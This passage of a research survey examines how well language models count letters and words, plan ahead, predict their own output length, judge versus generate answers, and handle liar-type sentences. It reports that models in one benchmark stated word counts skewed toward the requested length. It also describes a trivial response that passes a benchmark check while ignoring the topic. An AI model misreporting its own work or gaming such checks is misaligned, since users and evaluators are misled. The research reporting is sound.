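No one seems to have published a re-test on models from 2025 or 2026, including those trained to reason at length before they answer, though there may be results in a code repository or an evaluation suite. Among recent papers on language models' knowledge of language, *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2024 results without adding newer ones. Schneider and Anastasopoulos list models' understanding of sentences like "This sentence is short" among the directions that researchers have yet to pursue. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tests self-referential sentences, but they depend on one another's truth, which is a different problem from counting the words in a sentence.

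The 2024 scores shouldn't be assumed to hold for current models, and not every test of knowledge about language can be used to update them. For example, Arčon and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about the grammar of 2,660 languages. The best model, GPT-4o, got 36.7% right, and no model did better than always choosing the most common answer. Many of those languages have little presence on the web, so the result reflects what the models had read much more than whether they can count the words in an English sentence.

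A tester could repeat the verification test on a closed model using only its written answers, but the generation test would need more access.

### Why letters are hard for a model to see

There are more recent tests of the separate skills these sentences require, such as counting letters. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered that "undeclared" has eleven letters, when it has ten. The model receives the word as three tokens, "unde", "cl" and "ared", and each token reaches the network as a vocabulary entry with no spelling attached. To count the letters, the model has to have learned that these tokens have four, two and four letters, and then add the numbers.

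In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on letter-level tasks, none of which involves self-reference. Without written reasoning, the models correctly counted the letters in 97.7% of single-token English words, but only 46.2% of words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, they were correct for 100% and 75%.

Single-token words were the easiest, even though a model doesn't receive their letters separately. Such words probably appear often enough in training for a model to memorize their lengths. For a rare word split into several tokens, it has to add up the lengths of the tokens, and many of the errors were off by one. Gemma gave 14 as the length of both "osphresiology" and "verisimilarly", which have 13 letters each.

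Words with more tokens are also longer and rarer, so the fall from 97.7% to 46.2% can't be attributed to tokens alone. Larni and colleagues have better evidence from random strings of letters matched to the English words in length. If unfamiliarity were the problem, the random strings should be harder. Across all the tasks and settings, 25 of 197 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. Their tokens averaged 1.9 characters, against 3.2 for English words, so less of the spelling was hidden.

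A model that reasons in writing can avoid this problem by spelling a word out letter by letter, which makes each letter its own token, and then counting the letters. This may explain some of the improvement on long words, from 46.2% without reasoning to 75% with it. But Larni and colleagues ran the Qwen3.5 family, including a weak 2B model, only without reasoning, so some of the improvement may have come from leaving those models out.

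On other tasks, reasoning made no difference or lowered scores. Gemma scored about the same with and without it on the four easiest tasks, where it was already close to perfect. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, had to say whether strings were palindromes. Reasoning raised its score from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no solved examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when there were four. Nearly all of that drop came from real palindromes, which the model recognised 91% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Larni and colleagues suggest that the written steps introduce errors into a judgment the model could already make directly.

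They also present DeepSeek-R1-32B as a model that reasoning helps, because it found the longest of several strings 99.8% of the time with reasoning and 43.3% of the time in its other setting. But they explain that this other setting doesn't switch off the model's reasoning, so the comparison can't show what the reasoning contributed.

Larger Qwen3.5 models counted letters more accurately. With four solved examples, the 2B model was right on 69.8% of English words and random strings, the 9B model on 88.0% and the 27B model on 95.8%. Each of these counts covered a single word or string, but a sentence that states its own number of letters requires a count over all its words. A model that counts 97.7% of words correctly would get every word of a nine-word sentence right only 81% of the time, if its errors were independent.

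Tokenization should interfere less with counting words, because common words are often single tokens. Larni and colleagues didn't test word counting, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models still have GPT-4's trouble with it.

Larni and colleagues did test position, which many self-referential sentences also involve. Eight models had to copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. Given four solved examples, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored highest at 6.75%, and no other model got above 0.5%. Keeping track of a position over some 2,000 characters is much harder than finding the second-to-last word of a short sentence, so this doesn't mean that the same models would fail on "The penultimate word in this sentence is is". The strongest systems of 2026 may also have considerably better letter-level skills, since all eight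 models are fairly small and none is closed.

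## Why is it hard to write a sentence that is true of itself?

A reader can check "This sentence has thirty-one letters" by counting the letters once and comparing the total with the claim. Writing the sentence is harder because the letters in "thirty-one" count toward the total, so choosing a different number can change the right answer.

### A number that counts its own name

Take the sentence "This sentence has N letters", with N spelled out. The words "This", "sentence", "has" and "letters" have 4, 8, 3 and 7 letters, which makes 22. If $\ell(N)$ is the number of letters in the name of N, the sentence is true when

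$$N = 22 + \ell(N)$$

A solution to this equation is a fixed point, a value that a rule returns unchanged. The rule here is to put a number's name into the sentence and count the letters.

One way to find a fixed point is to guess a number, count the letters, and use the count as the next guess. The first three rows of the table show this, starting from twenty-nine.

| Number in the sentence | Letters in its name | Letters in the sentence |
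|---|---|---|
| twenty-nine | 10 | 32 |
| thirty-two | 9 | 31 |
| thirty-one | 9 | 31 |
| thirty-three | 11 | 33 |

The third guess is correct. "Thirty-three" also makes the sentence true, and no other number does. Every starting guess from one to forty leads to one of these two numbers.

The method doesn't always work. The sentence "This line has N letters" has 18 letters, not counting the number. With "twenty-eight" it has 29 letters, and with "twenty-nine" it has 28, so the guesses alternate forever. No number makes this sentence true. Changing "has" to "contains" fixes it: "This line contains thirty-two letters" has 32 letters.

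A writer can also avoid the circularity by choosing a form in which changing the number doesn't change the count. "This sentence has 22 letters" is true because digits aren't letters, so the number adds nothing to the count. Word counts are easy for a similar reason. Any number written as one word adds one to the count, so "This sentence has five words" would still have five words if "five" became "ninety".

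### Sentences that list their own letters

"There are eight e's in this sentence" is a slightly harder case. The other words contain seven e's and "eight" adds one. An autogram makes a claim like this about every letter it contains. Lee Sallows, a British electronics engineer, invented and named the form. One autogram begins "This sentence employs two a's, two c's, two d's, twenty-eight e's" and continues through the alphabet to "one z", leaving out the letters it doesn't use. All 21 of its claims about its own letters are true.

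In a sentence that lists its own letter counts, changing any one count makes others false. For example, replacing "twenty-eight e's" with "twenty-nine e's" removes one g, h and t and adds two n's, so the counts for those four letters are now wrong. Correcting "three g's" to "two g's" then changes the totals for e, h, o, r and w.

For each letter $x$, the stated count $n_x$ has to satisfy

$$n_x = c_x + \sum_y s_x(n_y)$$

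Here $c_x$ is the number of times $x$ appears in the fixed parts of the sentence, and $s_x(n_y)$ is the number of times $x$ appears in the count for letter $y$ when written in words. The sum runs over all the letters in the list, so each equation depends on the solutions to the others.

The names of the numbers below one hundred use sixteen different letters, so sixteen of the counts depend on one another. If each had ten plausible values, there would be $10^{16}$ combinations, and a computer that tested a million per second would need more than 300 years to try them all. A more efficient search can skip most of them, but it is still far easier to check a finished autogram, such as the one quoted above, which has only 167 letters to count.

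Douglas Hofstadter printed the first autogram, by Sallows, in his *Scientific American* column in January 1982. The following year Rudy Kousbroek published a Dutch autogram that used every letter of the alphabet and challenged Sallows to produce an English equivalent. Sallows built an electronic machine that eventually found one. He also searched extensively by computer for bare lists of letter counts, which have no introductory words to adjust, and conjectured that English has only three without padding.

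### Writing the number before the rest of the sentence

Sallows's machine could discard a wrong number and try another, but a language model that answers without written reasoning can't. Suppose it is writing "This sentence has N letters" and has reached the number. If it writes "thirty", it can still add "one" or "three" and produce a true sentence, but if it writes "twenty", no way of completing the number will make the planned sentence true. So the model must either work out the number before writing the first part of it or remember it from training.

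A model can also choose the number first and write the rest of the sentence to match. "This sentence has ten words because I added five more" is true, and its writer could have chosen "ten" before knowing how the sentence would end. They would then have had to keep count and end the sentence grammatically on the tenth word.

With a chain of thought, the model can try guesses like those in the table above before it commits to a number, as long as it counts correctly.

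A text-diffusion model works on all positions of its answer at once and refines them over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes such a model, which settles on a length before it settles on the words. In one example, the model's early estimate was close to the final length of 50 tokens. In another, it first answered 9 to a question about square numbers, then filled in the reasoning and changed the 9 to an 8. In principle, such a model could replace "twenty-nine" with "thirty-two" and then "thirty-one" in the answer itself, without a separate draft.

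### Do models plan ahead inside the network?

A model that writes from left to right could still plan the end of a sentence internally before reaching it. Researchers have mostly studied this with rhymes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model can improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it can choose "rabbit" first and build the line towards it. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began.

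Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in fourteen open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They gave each model the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let it write the second.

They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the last word of the second line from the network's internal state at a single position. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the first words of the second line. This was specific to rhyming. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

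A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Ma and Rui also used activation patching. They ran the model on a line ending in "fear", copied its internal state at one position, and inserted that state while the model completed the "fright" couplet. If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the state at that position had influenced the rhyme.

Replacing the state at the line break at every layer changed the rhyme in 67% of Gemma-3-27B's completions, but in at most 7% for each of the other thirteen models. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in the larger models of all three families, including in 76% of completions for Qwen3-32B and 75% for Llama-3.1-70B.

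Many of the models had information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B clearly used it there. This doesn't prove that the others improvise, because a replacement at the word "fright" would affect both a model that chose its rhyme at that word and one that looked back at the word when it needed a rhyme. The patching tests also used only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui note that an inserted state might influence the output even if the model doesn't normally read the state at that position.

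Even if a model picks its last word in advance, it may not choose the earlier words to fit. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a model chooses a goal, from backward planning, in which it uses that goal to choose the intermediate words. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only forward planning when Qwen3 models completed couplets. Steering the 8B and 14B models towards a new rhyme changed the last word. But when the unsteered models received the intermediate words from the steered line, they still produced the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The steered models had apparently done little to fit those words to the new rhyme.

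Writing a sentence that starts by stating its own word count requires planning backward, because every word after the number affects whether the number is right. It also requires an exact length, which writing a rhyme doesn't. None of these studies tested whether a model can do this kind of planning.

### Can a model tell how long its answer will be?

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on length in *How Much is Left?*. They trained linear probes to predict an answer's length in tokens from the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The main tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

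In every reported case, the probes predicted answer length better than always guessing the median. When Llama-3.1-8B answered school maths problems, its answers averaged about 227 tokens, and the probe's average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the median. The probe did much better when the prompt fixed the length. On requests to count down from a given number to zero, its average error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for the median.

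Some of the error is unavoidable, because a model that draws its tokens at random can give answers of different lengths to the same question. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each maths problem ten times, and the lengths typically differed from the median for that problem by 30 to 35 tokens. Even a perfect description of the model's tendencies would not be enough to predict the exact length of its next answer. To state the length correctly in advance, the model would have to write an answer that matched the length it had stated.

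The estimate also changes as the model writes. In Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often signals that it is about to correct itself. The probe may only have learned to associate that word with longer answers. But if the model then reworks its answer, a length it stated at the start is likely to be wrong.

Merzouk and colleagues could also make Llama's answers shorter or longer by pushing its internal state along the direction the probe had found. Average length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens. They didn't show that the model normally uses this estimate or can state it in words. Even an error of 5 tokens would usually be too large for a text that gives its own exact length.

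### How often do models state their own word count correctly?

Vasileva (2026) tested this directly in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, as part of a benchmark called Constraint Saturation Evaluation. The benchmark gives a model a topic and between one and twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types. A program then checks each constraint. Vasileva tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus.

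One constraint, labelled M2, requires the response to contain "This text contains exactly N words", where N is the response's actual word count in digits. M2 is one of three constraints that Vasileva calls "meta", but only M2 requires a claim about the text. M1 requires sentences whose last words begin with letters that spell a given word, such as "SPARK", and M3 requires a total word count divisible by a given number.

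| Constraint | Passed alone | Passed across all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| M1: last words spell a word | 39% | 20% |
| M2: states its own word count | 22% | 13% |
| M3: word count divisible by a given number | 24% | 22% |
| L4: first letters spell a word | 99% | 50% |

Averaged over the fifteen models, M2 passed in 22% of responses when it was the only constraint and in 7.6% when the prompt had eight or more. Its pass rate fell by about two thirds, but Vasileva lists it among the constraints that are nearly immune to added load because the drop is small in percentage points.

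The models differed a lot. Grok 4.1 passed M1 only 0.2% of the time, while GPT-5.5 passed 98.4% of the prompts that had a single constraint. If the 36 types had equal shares of those prompts, GPT-5.5 must have passed M2 at least 42% of the time, even if M2 accounted for all its failures. The 22% average for M2 therefore shouldn't be taken as the limit of what the best models can do.

M2 also has a very easy solution. A response consisting only of "This text contains exactly 6 words." passes because it has six words. It ignores the topic, but the program checks only the constraints. The benchmark never combines M2 with the rule that every word must be unique, on the grounds that the M2 phrase leads to repeated words. This response repeats no words, so Vasileva seems not to have considered it.

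A model writing a proper essay can put the M2 sentence at the end, count the words it has already written, and add six, without having to predict anything. So failure at M2 doesn't show that a model can't find a fixed point. The model may have chosen a number too early, miscounted a finished draft, or not looked for an easier form.

The other constraints suggest that controlling length exactly is a large part of the problem. When the prompt set an exact word count that the response didn't have to mention, the pass rate across all prompts was no more than 15%, close to the 13% for M2. The M3 pass rates of 22% to 24% look even worse, because luck alone could explain them with divisors of around four or five. A text of arbitrary length is divisible by four a quarter of the time and by five a fifth of the time. Luck would also explain why M3 barely got harder when there were more constraints.

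The difference between L4 and M1 is easier to connect to planning. Both require a set number of sentences whose initials spell a word, using the first word of each sentence in L4 and the last word in M1. In L4 the model can choose the required letter as it starts a sentence, while in M1 it has to steer the sentence towards a last word that begins with that letter. When each was the only constraint, the models passed L4 99% of the time and M1 39% of the time. Practice may account for some of the gap, since poems and puzzles that use first letters are far more common than ones that use last words.

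### Do plans, corrections and retries help?

Vasileva also tested three ways to improve the results, each on three models. The scores are for whole prompts with a mixture of constraints, so they don't show how much each method helps with M2.

Vasileva found that telling a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference compared with a control that allowed the same number of tokens. Claude 4.7 Opus and GPT-5.5 always followed the instruction, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed it 56% of the time, so the lack of improvement isn't just because the models ignored it. They may already have been planning without being told to.

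More room to write did help. With a larger token limit and no instruction to plan, DeepSeek could handle four constraints at once, up from two, before its success rate fell below 50%. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second among the fifteen models when its limit went from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. If a model drafts and counts in writing, a low limit may cut it off before it reaches an answer.

In the second test, the models were asked to check and revise their own responses. The share of prompts in which every constraint held rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus. DeepSeek, the weakest of the three, gained the most, which makes sense if a second pass mainly fixes near misses.

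Finally, Vasileva generated five responses to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any of them met all the constraints. A person might search for a self-describing sentence in a similar way, by writing several and keeping one that works. The pass rate rose most for GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick, by 22 to 24 percentage points. If the five attempts had succeeded or failed independently, the gains would have been 51 to 54 points. The five responses to a prompt nearly always had different wording, but they tended to fail together.

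A simple trick can also work better than careful revision. Another constraint requires seven sentences whose word counts form a palindrome, so that the first matches the last, the second matches the second-to-last, and so on. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted sentences, counted their words and corrected some of its mistakes, but in its final answer two of the three pairs still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B wrote four sentences and then repeated the first three in reverse order, which made its answer repetitive but ensured that the word counts matched.

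### What happens when models report their length?

*LIFEBench* (2025), a benchmark for length instructions, asked models to write a response of a requested length and then state at the end how many words they had actually written, not how many were requested. The text is finished by then, so the model has to count its words rather than predict how many it will write.

The reported counts were consistently closer to the requested length than the actual counts were. Hypothetically, a model that was asked for 1,000 words and wrote 700 might report 900. The model seems to adjust its report towards the requested number, which is a plausible answer. Models that reported their lengths more accurately also tended to follow length instructions better.

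A model can also state the length of its answer before writing it. *OUTLETS* (2026), a paper on predicting the length of model outputs, includes a prompt for the model to print an estimated word count on the first line and then answer. Engineers want such estimates to help servers schedule requests efficiently. The format is a weak test of self-knowledge because the model can write its answer to match the number it printed.

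*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) uses a program to do the counting. When the model writes a special marker, the program inserts the number of tokens generated so far. Models could use this count and still write coherently, and further training taught them to request it themselves. The tests used targets of 100 to 400 words or tokens and allowed an error of 10. That is accurate enough for a summary of about 300 words, but the sentence "This text contains exactly 300 words" is false if the text has 301.

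## Why can a model write one thing and endorse another?

A model may write an answer and then call it wrong when asked about it separately. It may also accept an answer that it would rarely write. Researchers call this mismatch the generator-validator gap. The generator and the validator are the same model, prompted in one case to answer a question and in the other to judge whether a particular answer is correct.

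*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. After "Olives are a kind of", the model's most likely next word is "fruit", but when asked whether olives are fruit, it answers "No". Conversely, it answers that a poodle is a mammal, but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

The olive answers contradict each other, but the poodle answers may not, because most people would finish the poodle sentence with "dog" and still agree that a poodle is a mammal.

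### Common wordings take up probability

The probabilities of all the possible answers to a question add up to 1, so a higher probability for one correct answer leaves less for the others. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, but a model that has learned from ordinary text will write the first far more often. Similarly, a model asked to name one of the seven noble gases is much more likely to say helium than oganesson. When a model judges answers instead, each answer has a separate probability of being correct, so a good judge can give each of the seven gases a probability close to 1.

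A model can assign a higher probability to a common wrong answer than to a rare right one, even if it would judge both correctly. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction for this.

They start with an idealised agent that is unsure which answers are correct. Its uncertainty can be represented by a set of answer keys. Each key marks every possible answer right or wrong and has some probability of being the true key. When asked for a correct answer, the agent draws a key according to these probabilities and picks an answer that the key marks right. When asked for an incorrect answer, it draws a key in the same way but picks an answer that the key marks wrong. To judge an answer $y$, it computes $p_V(y)$, the total probability of the keys that mark $y$ right.

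To write $y$ when asked for a correct answer, the agent has to draw a key that marks $y$ right and then choose $y$ over the other right answers. If $a(y)$ is the average probability of that choice, the probability of writing $y$ is

$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,a(y)$$

To write $y$ when asked for an incorrect answer, it has to draw a key that marks $y$ wrong and then choose $y$ over the other wrong answers, with average probability $b(y)$:

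$$p_{G'}(y) = (1 - p_V(y))\,b(y)$$

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot r(y), \qquad r(y) = \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}$$

The left side is the odds that the agent calls $y$ correct. If the agent favours common answers just as strongly when asked for an incorrect answer as when asked for a correct one, $a$ and $b$ are equal and $r$ is 1. The odds are then the probability of writing $y$ when asked for a correct answer, divided by the probability of writing it when asked for an incorrect one.

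Suppose the agent is 90% sure that oganesson is a noble gas but rarely mentions it, so that $a$ and $b$ are both .01. It names oganesson with probability .009 when asked for a noble gas and .001 when asked for something that isn't one. It is only 10% sure that hydrogen is a noble gas but often mentions it, so $a$ and $b$ are both .2 and the two probabilities are .02 and .18. When asked for a noble gas, the agent names hydrogen more than twice as often as oganesson. But dividing the first probability by the second gives 9 for oganesson and 1/9 for hydrogen, which are the odds that correspond to the original 90% and 10%.

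### A low probability for a true sentence

The same arithmetic applies to "The penultimate word in this sentence is ...", which is true if it ends in "is" and false if it ends in "sentence". The table uses invented probabilities and sets $r$ to 1.

| Ending | Probability when asked for a true ending | Probability when asked for a false ending | Odds of judging it true | Implied probability that it is true |
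|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence | .04 | .08 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| is | .002 | .0002 | 10 | 10/11 |

When asked for a true ending, this model is twenty times as likely to write "sentence" (loss 3.22) as "is" (loss 6.21), so it fails a test that compares the two losses. But when asked for a false ending, it is even more likely to write "sentence" and only a tenth as likely to write "is". Comparing the two prompts implies that the model judges "sentence" to be probably false and "is" almost certainly true, and both judgements are correct.

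A model could score 0% on generation and 100% on verification and still be consistent in what it treats as true. Equal scores wouldn't prove consistency either, since a model may assign a lower loss to some true endings only because their wording is common. The generation scores that Thrush and colleagues reported compare raw losses, so they can't show on their own that a model uses different knowledge to write and to judge.

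A tester could correct for this by measuring the probability of each ending twice, once after a request for a true sentence and once after a request for a false one. Rodriguez and colleagues also try a method that needs less computation, which divides by the probability of the answer without any question. That would backfire here because "is" is one of the most common words in English, so dividing by its overall frequency would count against the true ending. The true ending is unlikely because it creates the repetition "is is", which the measurement after a request for a false sentence would reflect but the word's overall frequency would not.

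### Where the correction breaks down

Real models differ from the agent in the derivation. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that language models have no internally consistent set of beliefs, and that a prompt may not bring out the beliefs a model does have. They expect requests for incorrect answers to work less well than requests for correct ones, because developers rarely train models to give wrong answers on purpose. The derivation also treats every answer as simply right or wrong, which doesn't suit the more ambiguous self-referential sentences.

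We can't measure the remainder $r$ directly, and the assumption that it is 1 matters more for some questions than for others. In the example above, "sentence" would come out as true only if its $r$ were above 2, and "is" would come out as false only if its $r$ were below 0.1. Those limits are wide, but $r$ can easily fall outside them when a question has a single right answer. If an agent is sure that Paris is the capital of France, it has no other correct answer to give, so $a$ is 1. It has thousands of wrong capitals to choose from, so $b$ for any one of them may be tiny, and so may $r$.

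If the penultimate-word sentence had to end after one more word, "is" would be the only true ending. An ideal agent that knew this would write "is" nearly every time, so a probability of .002 would be good evidence that the agent didn't know. The low probability is weaker evidence when the ending can have any length, because there are many other true endings, such as "not 'dog'".

Even so, the correction helps in practice. Rodriguez and colleagues tested it on two Gemma models, before any further training, using three tasks: following detailed writing instructions, completing Python functions, and naming members of a category such as furniture. The table shows how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect answer to the same prompt. Guessing would give 50%.

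| Task | Raw score | Corrected by the answer's overall probability | Corrected by a request for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | 57.5% | 81.0% | 64.5% |
| Python functions | 65.7% | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| Category members | 66.9% | 77.7% | 81.2% |

One writing prompt asked for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets, such as "[name]". A short email with too few placeholders had a higher raw score than a longer one that followed the instruction, partly because long answers tend to have lower raw scores, whether or not they are correct.

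The corrected scores also correlated more strongly with the models' own verdicts, with one exception. On the Python task, correcting by overall probability lowered the correlation from .34 to .22. Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless write that both corrections improved both measures on every task.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Wording can't explain the whole gap. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with the autograms in the previous section, and several studies have found that models judge better than they write.

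In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted to use models to screen answers to unsolved questions. They first tested the idea on 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of them correctly, but it judged other models' answers correctly 65% of the time. As models became more capable, their judging improved faster than their answering.

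These two percentages exaggerate the difference. Guessing almost never produces the right answer to an open-ended question, but it produces the right verdict half the time. A judge could have done even better here by rejecting every answer. None of the models answered more than about 20% of the questions correctly, so that judge would have been right about 80% of the time or more.

Another test compared methods of judging 500 answers. The reported percentages imply that only 65 of the answers were correct, so rejecting all of them would have been 87% accurate. The most accurate method, which combined repeated checks by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 85.4%. It was still useful as a filter, because 40% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 13% of all the answers, but it accepted only about a quarter of the correct ones.

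In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) had models judge one right and one wrong answer for each fact, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. They asked GPT 5.4 for the final scores of basketball games played around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If its verdicts are independent, it would judge both scores correctly for 70% of games. That is more than the 50% of games for which it produced the right score, but judging is still easier because the model is given the right score.

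Davidson and colleagues looked for the source of this gap by training eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". The training text contained no questions. All the models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them. With more training, most became as good at producing the answers as at recognising them. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

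The models also had trouble with facts that changed. After training on sentences that named a new cure for a disease, they wrote only the new cure but confirmed both the old and the new as correct. These answers can be consistent, because a disease can have two cures and nothing in the training text ruled out the first. But accepting two answers is clearly a mistake for something like a song chart, where only one song can hold a position in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

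All of this concerns facts that a model may have read. Davidson and colleagues distinguish these from computational cases, in which the model has to work out the answer. A new sentence that states its own word count is a computational case. Judging it may still be easier than writing it, but these experiments don't measure how much easier.

### Can models write what they can't judge?

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) seems to argue the opposite, proposing that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it.

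"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thirteen language datasets, covering tasks such as continuing a dialogue, summarising an article and answering commonsense questions. In one version of each task, the model wrote a response and human workers decided whether it was acceptable. In the other, the model had to choose the correct response from a list. At least one model did better than people at writing and worse at choosing on ten of the thirteen datasets, and both models did so on seven.

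GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article 100% of the time when the other options were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in subtle ways. People did well in both cases.

West and colleagues also asked the models questions about their own writing. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one. People answered questions about the models' texts better than the models did.

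They claim that a model understands less than a person who writes equally well, which can be true even if the model judges better than it writes. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Nie and Davidson, who compare two abilities of the same model. The models they tested are also old, and GPT-4's score of 19% in 2023 is weak evidence about current systems.

Later studies have tested whether models agree with themselves, without comparing them to people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (two words that almost rhyme). It then showed each model its own answer in a separate conversation and asked whether that answer was an example of the concept. All the models were inconsistent to some degree, but all did better than random. Their incoherence scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64,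 where lower is better.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a larger set of tests of this kind on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On their scale, 0 means a model agrees with itself no more often than chance, and 1 means it always does. The models averaged 0.89 when they gave a valid example of a concept and then judged it, but 0.60 when they gave a list of true examples.

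In one of the harder tests, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" became the right answer, and then answer its own question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with a standard error of 0.16, so it was no better than chance. But the score doesn't show whether the model rewrote the question badly or rewrote it well and then answered it wrongly. When a model disagrees with what it wrote, we can conclude only that the writing, the judging or both went wrong.

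### How far can training close the gap?

If a model judges better than it writes, researchers could use its verdicts to improve its writing. They have trained models to bring the two into closer agreement, adjusting either one to match the other, with mixed effects on accuracy.

RankAlign trains a model's judgements to match its writing. It takes pairs of answers and trains the model to say "Yes" more readily to the one it was more likely to write. Rodriguez and colleagues measured agreement as the correlation between the writing and judging scores across all the candidate answers, where 100 would be perfect. The correlation rose by an average of 31.8 points. For Gemma-2-2B on category questions like the poodle one, it rose from 76.4 to 94.2, and the model's judgements became only slightly less accurate.

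On trivia questions, the same model became more consistent but much less accurate. The correlation rose from 19.4 to 56.8, while the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 64% to 40%. Its ability to answer also declined, with its average score falling from 52.8 to 9.6 on a measure that gives 100 points when the correct answer is the model's first choice, 50 when it is the second, and so on. The two Llama models in the study lost little of their ability to answer.

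The frequency argument suggests why this direction is risky. If a model must be more likely to accept whatever it is more likely to write, it will learn to accept "heart attack" more readily than "myocardial infarction", although both are correct.

FLORA, the 2026 method, mostly works the other way. It takes two answers to the same prompt and trains the model to give a higher frequency-corrected writing score to the one it favours when judging. It also uses some answers that come with correct labels. With Gemma-4-31B on the Python task, the correlation rose from 22 to 76, and the share of pairs in which the correct program scored higher rose from 73% to 94%. Without the frequency correction, training raised the correlation to only 60 and the share to only 88%.

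FLORA was the best method at ranking correct answers higher in four of six combinations of model and task, and it tied for best in a fifth. In the sixth, ordinary training on the labelled answers did better, with 94% to FLORA's 89%. The models' judgements stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so FLORA didn't achieve agreement by making the judge worse.

These results are about how models rank a fixed set of answers. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't show that the trained models' first choices improved, so it's unclear how much better those models would be at writing a correct answer from scratch. The researchers also didn't test self-referential sentences, and they trained only those models whose verdicts already ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more than 65% of the time. Llama 2 70B scored 57% to 60% on a similar measure with the sentences from Thrush and colleagues, so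 it would have been too weak a judge to learn from, though a current model might be good enough.

A model can also close the gap and still be wrong, since a model that approves everything it writes has no gap. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared their consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had identified in earlier model answers. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after adjusting for their scores on medical exam questions. The pattern depends on differences among only ten models, and it disappeared when Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model. They also couldn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

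## How do models judge sentences whose truth depends on truth?

A reader can check "This sentence has five words" by counting. Counting doesn't help with "This sentence is false", because that sentence makes a claim about its own truth. If it is true, then it is false, because that is what it says. If it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Philosophers call this sentence the liar and have argued about it since antiquity.

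### No consistent value, two, or exactly one

"This sentence is true", known as the truth-teller, has the opposite problem. We can call it either true or false without contradiction, because its claim holds if it is true and fails if it is false, and nothing favours either value.

Two people can create a liar paradox without either mentioning their own statement. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011), Max says that Agnes's statement is true, and Agnes says that Max's is not. If Max is right, then so is Agnes, which makes Max wrong. If Max is wrong, then so is Agnes, which makes Max right.

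A circle of statements doesn't have to end in contradiction, though. Suppose that three people make one statement each:

- A: "B's statement is true."
- B: "C's statement is false."
- C: "A's statement is false, but B's is true."

There are eight ways to mark the three statements true or false, and only one is consistent. A's statement is true exactly when B's is, so C is wrong to claim that they differ. So B is right, and therefore A is too.

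Someone who only follows the references never gets this far, because A's statement depends on B's, B's on C's, and C's on the other two. Guessing and correcting can also fail. If we start by marking all three statements false and then repeatedly recompute them all at once, the marks cycle through three wrong combinations and never reach the right one.

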